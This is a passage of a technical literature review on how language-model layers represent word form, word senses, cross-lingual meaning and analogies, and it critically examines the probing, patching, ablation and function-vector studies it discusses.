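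These numbers aren't directly comparable with Diera and Scherp's accuracies, because Cao and colleagues used the final layer for their main results and their relations differ greatly in frequency, with only 137 pairs of senses for antonyms against 3,571 for hypernyms. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the readable information about a relation depends on the model processing both words together. A model that processes *happy* and *sad* in one sentence can compute that they are opposites, even if the two words' separate states don't show it in any simple way.

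Both studies also found that models capture the direction of a relation poorly. Diera and Scherp reversed the word order, which should have switched the probe's answer between hyponym and hypernym. On Llama, its accuracy for pairs originally labelled as hyponyms fell from 89% to 65%. Cao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the probe identified the relation in both orders, and no model scored above 0.18 after the control.

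Cao and colleagues also measured how much of the signal comes from the word and how much from its context. To remove the word from LLaMA, they used the state of the token before it, which the word cannot affect. To remove the context, they made the model attend equally to all tokens or only to the word itself. For hypernyms, removing the word lowered LLaMA's score by 0.17 on average, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT, which reads in both directions, the drops were 0.11 and 0.15. So even at LLaMA's final layer, the information the probe finds about a word's meaning depends heavily on which word it is.

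### The same meaning in five languages

*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) uses translation to change the wording of a sentence while holding its meaning fixed. English paraphrases usually share at least a few words, and translation can remove nearly all of that overlap. The study's 1,200 sentences, in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, express 40 properties, such as *hot*, in ten domains. For each property, every language has two sentences that are close translations across languages and four that express the property more freely. The sentences for *hot* include *The object is hot* and *You would burn yourself on it*. Native speakers' judgements matched the intended property in 94.5% of 960 cases.

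Godoy Ortiz compares averaged hidden states in four models with about three to five billion parameters, without training a classifier. If the states reflected meaning, they should be most similar for sentences about the same property, less similar for sentences from the same domain, and least similar for sentences from different domains. With ordinary cosine similarity, the sentences grouped by language instead, and the expected order appeared in only two of Gemma's 43 layers and in no layer of Pythia, Llama or Qwen.

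The order appeared when Godoy Ortiz removed the few directions along which the sentences varied most. With five directions removed, or eight for Pythia, it held in 21% of layers in Pythia, 59% in Llama, 76% in Qwen and 19% in Gemma. Removing directions also improved results on a retrieval test, which involved matching a sentence with one about the same property from among 40 candidates in another language. At mid-depth, the success rate rose from 23% to 61% in Llama and from 35% to 73% in Qwen, compared with a chance rate of 2.5%.

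Rizwan and colleagues' triplet test uses ordinary distances, so some of its failures may come from a few dominant directions that hide differences in meaning. Rerunning the test with those directions removed would show how many failures they cause. But they may not fully explain the dip in the middle layers. Even after the correction, Gemma's retrieval rate fell from 70% at about a third of its depth to 33% at half. That drop overlaps with the range where Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in an earlier version of Gemma.

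Wording still has a strong effect even when meaning can be detected. Godoy Ortiz also used *Mahalanobis distance*, which divides the difference along each direction by the usual spread of the sentences in that direction. If the usual spread is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a difference of 10 in the first counts as 1, while a difference of 2 in the second counts as 2. By this measure, close translations were nearest to each other, but free rewordings of the same property were farther apart than sentences about different subjects. This order held in 84% to 100% of layers. When Godoy Ortiz estimated the spread from other sentences, close translations stayed nearest in all 92 tests, but the full order held in only 41.

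A second set of 3,840 sentences varies the meaning while keeping the number of tokens nearly constant. Some phrases become more specific, from *report* to *environmental audit report*, while others gain only typical details, as in *written dated report*. In all four models, the more specific phrases moved farther from the starting point at every layer, though the difference was within the margin of error at many layers. The added words differ in more than specificity, since *environmental* is probably less predictable before *report* than *written* is.

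### Form, meaning and use

This evidence partly supports the idea that early layers handle form and late layers handle meaning. Words are easiest to identify in early layers, and the best layers for comparing sentences by meaning are usually late. But inflection, which is also part of form, stays readable in almost every layer, and word relations can be read at most depths. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, results for both form and meaning got worse in the middle layers. The order is therefore only a tendency, which varies with the property, the model and the measure, and one kind of information does not replace the other.

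A model may also not use information that a probe can read. If no later layer uses a particular number in the hidden state, a probe could still read that number perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output.

Some of the studies changed hidden states, but most of these measured the effect on a probe. Li and Subramani added the average difference between past-tense and *-ing* forms to the state of a word such as *jumped*, which often changed the label their classifier assigned. Diera and Scherp broke Llama's states down into 32,768 features and inserted the 256 most associated with a relation into states for unrelated words. This raised the share of cases in which the probe predicted that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. The probe had helped select those features, so the result is weak evidence of how Llama uses them, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about its output.

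Rizwan and colleagues come closer to testing whether the model uses wording. They changed 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B by editing its weights, then asked about facts that should have stayed the same. The model's top prediction changed for 57% of prompts worded like the edits and 49% of prompts worded differently. Shared wording therefore affected the model's output as well as its hidden states. The difference is modest compared with the general disruption from the edits, and it doesn't show which layers were responsible, which activation patching can test.

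## Ambiguous words: distance compared with causal effect

An ambiguous word starts from the same embedding in every sentence, so any difference in meaning between its later states must come from the context. Researchers have measured how far apart these states are at each layer. A few have also tested whether the difference affects the model's predictions.

### Layer profiles of word senses

In an early study of decoders, Liu and colleagues (2024, a different group from the Liu and colleagues cited above) tested the 32 layers of Llama 2 on the Word-in-Context task, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that information about word meaning in that study peaked around layers 6 to 8. In models like BERT, later layers are usually more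 informative.

Other models have different profiles. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models. For each of 100 English homonyms, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences per sense, and linguists checked them. Ma and colleagues define similarity as 90 minus the angle between two states in degrees, and compute a disambiguation score at each layer:

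D = (same-sense similarity − same-sense baseline) − (different-sense similarity − different-sense baseline)

The baselines are similarities between randomly chosen words, either within the sentences for one sense or across the two sets of sentences. Suppose the states of *bank* are 40 degrees apart for the same sense and 55 degrees apart for different senses, while random words are 60 degrees apart within a set and 65 degrees apart across sets. Similarity here is 90 degrees minus the angle, so the score is (50 − 30) − (35 − 25), or 10. The raw gap for *bank* is 15 degrees, but 5 of those would appear for any word because the two sets are about different things.

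| Model | Where the score peaks in English | Peak score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Layer 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 17 of 24 | 8.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | Layer 36 of 36 | 15.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | Layer 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First third | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | First or middle third | 15.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, which reads in both directions | Layer 12 of 24 | 25.3 |

Even within the GPT-2 family, the peak varies from three quarters of the way through the network to the last layer. It also depends on the language; in Chinese, GPT-2 Small's score peaks at layer 6 and reaches only 1.9.

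Ma and colleagues conclude that models that read in both directions represent homonyms better than much larger decoders. This holds for DeBERTa but not for every such model, since XLM-RoBERTa-base scores only 7.8. The comparison is also unfair to decoders when the cue follows the homonym.

Marques and colleagues offer a way to collect such data without writing sentences. Their toolkit finds *bridge forms*, words that occur in several subject areas with a different sense in each, such as *current* in Wikipedia articles on physics, economics and physical geography. At every layer, it computes a *silhouette score* for two subject areas at a time. For one occurrence of the word, let a be its average distance to the other occurrences in its own area and b its average distance to those in the other area:

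silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. Halving every distance doesn't change the score, so it is easier to compare across layers than a raw distance. With three areas, b would be the distance to the nearest other area only, so adding a third area could lower the score for two well-separated areas.

The manual reports no results. Its design guarantees that any separation comes from context, but contexts can differ in topic as well as in the word's sense. For example, the states of *energy* might differ between physics and economics articles partly because the topics differ. Ma and colleagues address this problem with random-word baselines.

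### Human judgements as a standard

None of these measures shows how different two senses should be. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, asked people to rate how similar a word's meaning was in two short sentences. Their 28 nouns include *newspaper*, which can mean a company, an object or its contents. Some also have an unrelated meaning. For example, *magazine* can also mean something that stores ammunition.

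| Comparison | Average human rating (0 to 1) | Average cosine similarity in BERT Large |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The cosines, computed from the sum of BERT's last four layers, follow the same order as the human ratings and correlate with them at 0.69, but they are much higher for unrelated meanings than the ratings are. Haber and Poesio had to exclude GPT-2 because their sentences begin with *The* and the noun, so the noun had identical states in every context. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) compared BERT-like models with human judgements for ambiguous Spanish nouns. The distance between a noun's states changed differently across layers depending on the model's architecture and size, but they tested no other kind of model.

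Scott and colleagues set out to explain an earlier finding about decoders trained to follow instructions. The models' similarity ratings for ambiguous words moderately tracked human ratings, but only weakly matched the similarities between the models' own internal states.

### Distance and prediction in three models

Scott and colleagues recorded the state of each ambiguous word at every layer and compared its two contexts in three ways. First, they measured the cosine distance between the two states. Next, they used the logit lens to turn each state into scores for the next token and measured the cosine distance between those scores. Finally, they converted the scores into probabilities and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

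The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. GPT-2 figures are averages, except for the swaps, and distances for the other models are medians. Some divergences in Llama and Qwen were too extreme to average, so Scott and colleagues ranked them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between states | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 |
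| Distance between token scores | Rises throughout | 0.51, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.71 in middle layers, 0.61 in late ones |
| Divergence between predictions | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 | Rank: 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 | Rank: 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |
| Top ten tokens matching the source after a swap | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

In all three models, the states move apart and then partly back together, while the measured predictions keep moving apart. Polysemes show almost the same pattern. In GPT-2, their distances are 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153, so related senses are nearly as far apart as unrelated ones.

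This differs sharply from the human ratings, but people may consider the senses of Scott and colleagues' polysemes, such as *mouse* and *cloud*, further apart than those of *newspaper*. The distances may also reflect the surrounding words more than the sense. Scott and colleagues did not include pairs of sentences that use a word in the same sense, which would have shown how much of the distance context alone produces.

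They conclude that predictions differ most in the layers where the states differ least. The figures support a weaker claim, because the states are even closer together in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen. In Qwen, the distance also rises again to 0.50 at the last layer. They chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the first results, so the very small p-values for differences between these groups somewhat overstate the evidence.

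At every layer of Llama, homonyms are further apart than the reordered words in the word-order control, but the control distances also rise and then fall. They drop by 15% from middle to late layers, compared with 12% for homonyms. The late convergence in Llama may therefore be a general property of its layers and have little to do with ambiguity. Scott and colleagues did not compute predictions for the control sentences, so it is also unclear whether the growing divergence is specific to ambiguous words.

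Distance between two states is also different from how easily a probe can tell a word's senses apart. Scott and colleagues found the largest distances in the middle layers, but Rizwan and colleagues' probes for word senses got worse around mid-depth in Llama 3.2. Scott and colleagues trained no probes and left that test to future work.

### How states can converge while predictions diverge

It may seem contradictory for two states to move closer while their predictions move apart. The explanation lies in the output matrix, W. For two states a and b, the difference between their token scores is:

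Wa − Wb = W(a − b)

The matrix stretches differences in some directions and shrinks them in others, whereas cosine distance weights all directions equally. A small difference can therefore reverse the prediction if it lies in a direction that the matrix stretches, while even a large one has no effect in a direction that the matrix maps to zero.

Suppose that states have two coordinates and that only *manager* or *erosion* can follow *bank*. The output matrix gives *manager* a score equal to the first coordinate and *erosion* the negative of that score. The second coordinate affects neither score.

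| Invented values | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| State of *bank*, money context | (5, 5) | (1, 7) |
| State of *bank*, river context | (5, −5) | (−1, 7) |
| Cosine distance | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Probability of *manager*, money context | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| Probability of *manager*, river context | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| Divergence between predictions | 0 | 1.5 |

At the middle layer, the two states are at right angles, but both predict *manager* because they differ only in the coordinate that has no effect on the matrix's output. By the late layer, they point in almost the same direction but make opposite predictions. All four states have the same length. If the matrix's entries were three times as large, the late divergence would rise from 1.5 to 6.0, while the cosine distance would stay at 0.04.

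Vector length can produce the same pattern. Multiplying both late states by five leaves their cosine distance at 0.04 but raises the divergence to 10. Models normally prevent this by rescaling the final state before applying the output matrix. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying each state directly by the matrix and do not mention rescaling. If they did not rescale, their divergences would grow with depth partly because the vectors get longer.

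The size of the divergences supports this. If Scott and colleagues used natural logarithms, GPT-2's late average of 16.45 means that a token likely in one context is typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. That is hard to believe when words such as *and* or *is* could follow *bank* in either sense. Scott and colleagues attribute the infinite values in Llama to almost certain predictions, but predictions of the word after *bank* should rarely be that certain.

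The distance between token scores is a useful check because it does not depend on the length of the states. In GPT-2, this distance grows throughout, from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410 for polysemes, so the output matrix seems to bring out a difference that looks smaller when measured between the states themselves. In Llama and Qwen, however, it falls in the late layers, and only the length-sensitive divergence keeps growing. The evidence for the output-matrix explanation is therefore stronger in GPT-2 than in the two larger models. Repeating the analysis with the models' usual rescaling would show whether the predictions still diverge steadily.

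### Swapping states between contexts

Activation patching avoids this problem because it uses the model's output. Scott and colleagues swapped the ambiguous word's state between the two sentences, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. Swaps in late layers transferred about 95% of these tokens in all three models, for both homonyms and polysemes. They take this as causal evidence that late states still carry the distinction between senses, even though those states look more alike.

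The result is weaker evidence about word sense than it appears. In one pair, *The steep bank holds the water* and *The local bank holds my money*, *bank* is the third of six words. Replacing its last-layer state could not change a prediction made at the end of the sentence, because later words would have no remaining layer in which to attend to it. The near-complete transfer therefore implies that Scott and colleagues measured the prediction at *bank* itself.

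At that position, the model computes its prediction from the state that Scott and colleagues replaced. A swap after the final layer must transfer 100% of the prediction, whatever the state contains. A swap one or two layers earlier leaves only those layers for the original context to restore the old prediction. Swapping the state of *hotel* or even *the* between two sentences should therefore also give a high figure. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that swaps work equally well in both directions, which they offer as further evidence of encoded meaning.

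The paper also reports *swap effectiveness*, the new prediction's divergence from the original prediction divided by its divergence from the source prediction. Typical values in late layers range from about 300 to 1,300. These values are less impressive than they look because the ratio becomes infinite when the new prediction matches the source prediction exactly, as it must after the last layer.

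The middle layers are more informative. Swapping homonym states there transfers 66% to 79% of the top ten tokens, even though a large part of the network has yet to run, so much of the context's effect on the next word has already reached the ambiguous word's state. Swaps in early layers give an overlap of 23% to 34%, but some of this may exist without any swap, since two contexts can share likely next words.

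Even the middle-layer effect may not come from the word's sense. Swapping a state also swaps everything else the model has gathered from the context, including grammar, and many of the homonyms change part of speech between senses. Ma and colleagues handle this better in their distance measurements, because half of their homonyms keep the same part of speech.

A stronger experiment would swap the state at one word and measure the prediction after a later one. For example, a researcher could swap only the state of *bank* between *The boat reached the bank and then the* and *The thief reached the bank and then the*, then measure the prediction after the last word. The swap could affect that prediction only if the later words used the swapped state. Repeating the experiment with *hotel* in place of *bank* would show how much transfer comes from the general context. Clearly more transfer with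 *bank* than with *hotel* would be evidence that the model uses the word's sense.

### Removing single layers

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts disappeared from the layers above. They always left the first two to four layers intact.

| Model | Loss of distance between states | Loss of divergence between predictions |
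|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nearly 100% in the first half, about 10% in late layers | Also falls steeply after layer 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 8% early, 14% middle, 4% late | 100% early and middle, 95% late |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% early, 99.9% middle, about 5% late | 100% until about layer 30, then falls to about 10% |

In GPT-2 and Qwen, removing an early layer eliminates both the distance and the difference in predictions, while removing a late layer has little effect. In Llama, the distance remains whichever layer is removed, but the difference in predictions does not. Scott and colleagues could not explain Llama's different result by architecture, since Llama and Qwen share several design features that GPT-2 lacks. They did not test the differences between models statistically.

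These results are hard to interpret because Scott and colleagues do not make clear what they set to zero. Removing only what a layer adds would leave the earlier layers' work in place. But they describe zeroing the residual stream, which would also erase everything the earlier layers had added. Late removals should then do the most damage, because few layers would remain to rebuild the difference from context, but the results for GPT-2 and Qwen show the opposite.

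A zeroed state is also unlike the states that occur in training, so the later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Replacing the state with its average over other sentences would be a fairer test. Scott and colleagues cite Lad and others (2025), who found that models kept most of their next-token accuracy when researchers deleted or swapped middle layers.

### The conflict over late layers

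In a 150-prompt study of GPT-2 Small, Pandey and colleagues found that the distance between the two contexts of an ambiguous word keeps growing to the last layer. Scott and colleagues, by contrast, found that this distance shrinks by about a fifth after the middle layers.

| | Pandey and colleagues | Scott and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items for GPT-2 Small | 15 pairs | 167 homonym pairs | 100 homonyms, 20 sentences each |
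| Vectors | Word or whole prompt (unclear) | Ambiguous word only | Ambiguous word only |
| Measure | Straight-line distance after rescaling to length 1 | Cosine distance | Angles, corrected for same-sense pairs and baselines |
| Reported pattern | Rises from 0.11 to 0.67 at the last layer | Peaks in layers 4–8, then partly falls | Peaks at layer 9, then falls |

The choice of distance measure does not explain the conflict, because the two measures rise and fall together. On Pandey and colleagues' scale, Scott and colleagues' average distance rises from about 0.37 to 0.66 in the middle layers, then falls to 0.58. Pandey and colleagues report a similar peak, 0.67, but at the end.

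Pooling is a more likely cause. If Pandey and colleagues averaged over each prompt, a first token that dominates the average but fades in the last layers could by itself produce a late rise. But this would not easily explain the steady growth they describe from layer 5. The teams also used different software, which may record the last state before or after the model's final rescaling.

The number of items matters less for the conflict than the figure caption that refers to "mock data" and the inconsistent growth ratios and starting depths. A rise from 0.11 to 0.67 would be easy to detect with 15 pairs if the measurements were sound, although so few words are weak evidence about homonyms in general.

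Scott and colleagues' data have faults too, but these are unlikely to produce a peak in the middle. The pairs with identical wording up to the ambiguous word always have a distance of zero, so they lower the whole curve by the same proportion. In a few other pairs, the ambiguous word starts one of the sentences, as in *Pick an apple from the tree*, and the capital letter makes it a different token from *pick*. This would mostly add distance in the early layers.

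Ma and colleagues' results independently support a peak before the final layer in GPT-2 Small. Their layer 9 is probably the same as layer 8 in Scott and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 0. Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, another model that Pandey and colleagues tested. Its score falls in the later layers, whereas Pandey and colleagues report that the distance between senses grows to 5.1 times its starting value. Both results could be true, because Ma and colleagues subtract same-sense similarity. If later layers pushed all uses of a word further apart, the raw distance between senses could grow while the score fell.

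For GPT-2 Small, the evidence better supports a peak in the middle layers followed by partial convergence than a steady rise to the last layer. This pattern may not hold for all decoders, since Ma and colleagues' scores peak at the last layer in the two largest GPT-2 models.

In Scott and colleagues' experiments, early swaps changed the next-word prediction much less than later ones, whereas Pandey and colleagues suggested that interventions may work better before the senses separate. An early state of *bank* contains little information from its source sentence, and the remaining layers can still use the original context. An early intervention might work better if it changed the cue, such as *river*, instead of the ambiguous word.

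## Interventions on analogies

To complete *Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to*, a model has to find the relation between the first two terms and then apply it to the third. It can fail at either step. An older theory treats both steps as simple arithmetic on word vectors, and much of the research on transformers starts from this theory.

### The parallelogram hypothesis

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a mental space and relations are the differences between points (recounted in Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*). The idea returned with word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, learned from large collections of text. In the best-known example, cited in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013),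 *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector closest to that of *queen*.

In two dimensions, let the first coordinate stand for gender and the second for royal status, so that *man* is (1, 2), *woman* (3, 2), *king* (1, 6) and *queen* (3, 6). Then:

king − man + woman = (1, 6) − (1, 2) + (3, 2) = (3, 6)

The result is exactly *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* equals the step from *king* to *queen*, so the four points form a parallelogram. In a real embedding, the result almost never exactly matches a word's vector, so researchers choose the word with the highest cosine similarity to it.

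In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) objected that analogy arithmetic can give the right answer even when the vector between the first two words differs from the vector between the second two. Researchers usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers. When Linzen left them in, the nearest word was the third term of the analogy in 93% of cases and the second term in another 5%. For *man is to woman as king is to*, the arithmetic would therefore typically return *king*.

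Once the inputs are excluded, the method may just be picking the third term's nearest neighbour. Suppose *banana* is (5, 1), *bananas* (5, 1.5), *cow* (1, 5), *cows* (1.5, 5) and *horse* (3, 4). The steps from singular to plural are at right angles, so the two pairs share no offset. Adding the banana step to *cow* gives (1, 5.5), which is 1 degree from *cow*, 6 degrees from *cows* and 27 degrees from *horse*. With *cow* excluded, the method returns *cows*, and it would do the same if we subtracted the banana step instead of adding it.

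Linzen found this effect in real embeddings. For plurals, ignoring the first pair and choosing the nearest neighbour of the third term was correct 70% of the time, and reversing the offset was correct 45% of the time. The full method still beat these baselines in all 14 categories he tested, so the offsets contained some information.

Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy, from 69% for naming the state of a US city to 17% for naming a city in a state. A constant offset can't represent this kind of relation, because if Chicago and Springfield both differed from Illinois by the same vector, they would have identical vectors. Opposites cause a similar problem, since the same offset would have to lead from *possible* to *impossible* and back. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) likewise found that the parallelogram fits some relations better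 than others, and traced deeper limits to the geometry of vector spaces.

### Word arithmetic inside transformers

A hidden state contains not only a word's meaning but also information such as its spelling and grammar, which can make the arithmetic give the wrong answer. For example, if the vectors above had a third coordinate for spelling, with a value of 5 for *king*, −5 for *queen* and 0 for the others, the result would be (3, 6, 5). This has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with *king* but only 0.29 with *queen*. Ignoring the third coordinate restores the right answer.

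In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used attention heads to filter the states of Llama-2-7B in this way. An attention block consists of many heads, each of which reads from earlier tokens and adds its own result to the residual stream. Two matrices, V and O, determine what a head passes on from the state it reads. Some heads copy the meanings of earlier words, while others copy exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrix products of the 80 heads that copy meaning most strongly:

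L = Σ OV

They multiplied each word's state by L before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 47% with the raw states to 80%, with results such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing*. For capital cities, this was as accurate as the model itself when given five worked examples. The heads that copy exact tokens worked better for spelling changes, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*.

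The test was easier than a search through a whole vocabulary because the candidate answers were only the words in each task. Keeping the input words among the candidates made it harder, and many of the wrong answers were inputs, as in Linzen's results. The experiment doesn't show that Llama-2 completes analogies by this arithmetic, because the researchers ran each word through the model separately, after a fixed phrase such as *She travelled to*, and did the adding and subtracting themselves.

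Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models that were given worked examples of three simple tasks: naming capital cities, capitalising words and forming past tenses. A key part of how the models applied each relation was adding a single vector, usually in a feed-forward block.

Liu and colleagues asked 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies, and measured how parallel the vector differences between the two word pairs in each analogy were. In GloVe, an older word embedding, analogies with more parallel differences tended to get higher ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19. In the hidden states of four open models, the coefficients were only 0.03 to 0.09, and lower still when the model read the words as part of the analogy. They conclude there is little evidence of internal parallelograms, although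 the models' answers fit parallelograms in GloVe better than people's answers do. However, they used unfiltered states, so they could have missed a parallelogram confined to a subspace like the one Feucht and colleagues found.

### Concept vectors and function vectors

A prompt can also present an analogy as a series of examples, such as *hot → cold, big → small, clean →*. Todd and others (2024) found that a few attention heads carry enough information about such a task to make the model perform it in another prompt. To find these heads, researchers scramble the examples (*house → cold, eagle → small, clean →*), insert one head's average output from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of *dirty* rises. The sum of the most effective heads' average outputs is a *function vector*. Adding the function vector for opposites while a model processes the prompt *fast:* can make it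 answer *slow*.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested whether function vectors represent the relation alone. In two Llama 3.1 models, the function vectors for multiple-choice questions were similar whether the relation was *opposite* or *category*, so they also reflected the format of the question. The team therefore looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in any language or format, and different for different relations. They call the sum of the three best heads' outputs a *concept vector*. For a given relation, concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions.

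The concept vector sometimes matched the correct relation even when the model's answer was wrong, which is consistent with a model finding a relation without applying it. Without examples in the prompt, concept vectors started the task successfully in only 14% of cases in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors. When a prompt mixed examples of opposites with French translations, adding the concept vector for opposites pushed the model towards giving opposites, but this worked best with the vector at ten times its normal size. Concept vectors can therefore influence an answer, but the model may not normally depend on them.

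Not every relation had such a vector. For *previous* and *next*, no head came close to the consistency found for the verbal relations, even though the larger model was 98% accurate on familiar lists such as the days of the week. The model may have relied on knowledge of each list. In puzzles that require the next letter, its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and zero when the alphabet was heavily rearranged.

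*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a follow-up with seven relations and four models, compared the 20 highest-ranked heads of each kind. The two sets shared at most four heads in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B. In one mixed prompt, the model had to respond to *salty*. A function vector taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because the answers to those questions began with a bracket. The concept vector from the same questions raised the probability of *sweet* by 35 points.

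The heads that represent a relation most consistently are therefore mostly different from those that make the model apply it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect a relation that function heads then execute. But the concept heads could instead be a backup that contributes little to ordinary answers, and the experiments do not show which explanation is correct. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division between aligning relations and applying them in small models trained on artificial analogies.

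### Reading the relation in successes and failures

Lee and colleagues looked for both operations in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using analogies like the *Persuasion* and *1984* one. They compared successes with failures after excluding cases where the model lacked the necessary knowledge or could have used a shortcut.

They began with attention knockout, blocking the final *to* from attending to one earlier term at a time. Each knockout covered a fifth of the model's layers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, which they consider representative.

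| Term that the final *to* could not attend to | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| *Persuasion* | Little at any depth |
| *Jane Austen* | Large, mainly in the mid-upper layers |
| *as* | Large for failed analogies, in early to middle layers |
| *1984* | Large, in slightly later layers than for *Jane Austen* |

The model may still use *Persuasion*, because the *Jane Austen* tokens can attend to it and pass the information on. The result for *as* is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues measured the loss of correct answers for successes but counted any change in the text for failures. If the model had lower confidence in its wrong answers, those answers would have been easier to change.

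The researchers then used Patchscopes to test which information the states contained. They distinguished an entity's attributes, such as Jane Austen being an English novelist, from its relation to the other term, *author of*. Attributes were readable in the second and third terms up to the mid-upper layers, whether or not the model completed the analogy. The attribute test was lenient, since a description passed if it mentioned any one of the related names found in 100 Wikipedia paragraphs. The relation was readable much less often when the model failed, most clearly in the mid-upper layers. When the model succeeded, the relation remained readable in the third term up to the upper layers.

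Lee and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models fail partly because they haven't encoded the relation. But causal attention makes the state of *Jane Austen* the same whether *1984* or another book follows. Any difference in the second term must therefore come from differences between the first pairs in the two samples. For example, the successes may include more famous books and authors. Comparing successes and failures that share a first pair would remove this problem, and any remaining difference would have to arise at *as* or later.

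### Whether the decoding prompt supplies the relation

To decode the relation from *Jane Austen*, Lee and colleagues inserted the model's state for that name at the X in a prompt ending *Persuasion is to X*. Three examples, such as *Japan is to Tokyo: capital of*, preceded this line. The model was supposed to continue with *author of*, which it could not copy because none of the examples contained that relation.

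However, the prompt contains the other half of the pair. If the inserted state conveys only that X is Jane Austen, a model that knows *Persuasion* can work out the relation *author of* in the remaining layers. The prompt for the third term helps even more because it ends with *X is to George Orwell*, which includes the answer to the analogy.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested Patchscopes on six kinds of facts, such as the currency of a country. Patchscopes produced the correct answer in 38% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 27% with Ministral 8B. The models did better, at 64% and 68%, when they received the original text with the question and no inserted hidden state. A correct description may therefore require only knowing which words the model had read.

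Lee and colleagues used the same prompt wording for successes and failures, so the wording alone cannot explain why the relation was readable less often in failures. But the wording could affect some pairs more than others. Their knowledge filter does not test whether a model can name the relation when given a pair such as *Persuasion* and *Jane Austen*, and the relation may be harder to name for the pairs in the failed group.

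A simple control would be to take the state of *Jane Austen* from a sentence without an analogy, such as *My sister likes Jane Austen*, and insert it into the same decoding prompt. If *author of* appeared just as often, the relation would not have to come from the original state. Lee and colleagues do not report such a control, so their decoding results suggest but don't establish that the states encode the relation.

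### Correcting failed analogies

Lee and colleagues also tried to correct the failures. They replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from a successful analogy that had the same relation. For example, *Persuasion is to Jane Austen* might become *The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle*. They did this for only three relations: author, composer and official language.

If the new pair didn't help, they copied the state of its second term into the position of *as*. They tried every combination of source and target layers and reported the one that corrected the most answers. Copying from layers up to the middle of the network into early layers at *as* worked best.

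| Model | Failures corrected by a new first pair | Remaining failures corrected by patching | Total corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% | 44.7% |

The second percentage applies only to the failures left after the first step. For Gemma, 38.1% of the remaining 61.6% is 23.5% of all failures, which brings the total to 61.9%.

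Lee and colleagues interpret the first step as correcting failures to extract the relation, and the second as correcting failures to pass it on. They contrast this with earlier research on people, which found that they have difficulty extracting a relation but can apply it fairly easily.

The first step lacks a control. The model had failed every analogy in the test, so any change to the prompt could only raise the number of correct answers. Replacing the first pair with one from another failed analogy would show how many answers a change of wording corrects on its own. Some new pairs may also contain the answer. If the new pair ends in *English* and the right answer is also *English*, the model only has to copy it, and Lee and colleagues don't describe excluding such cases.

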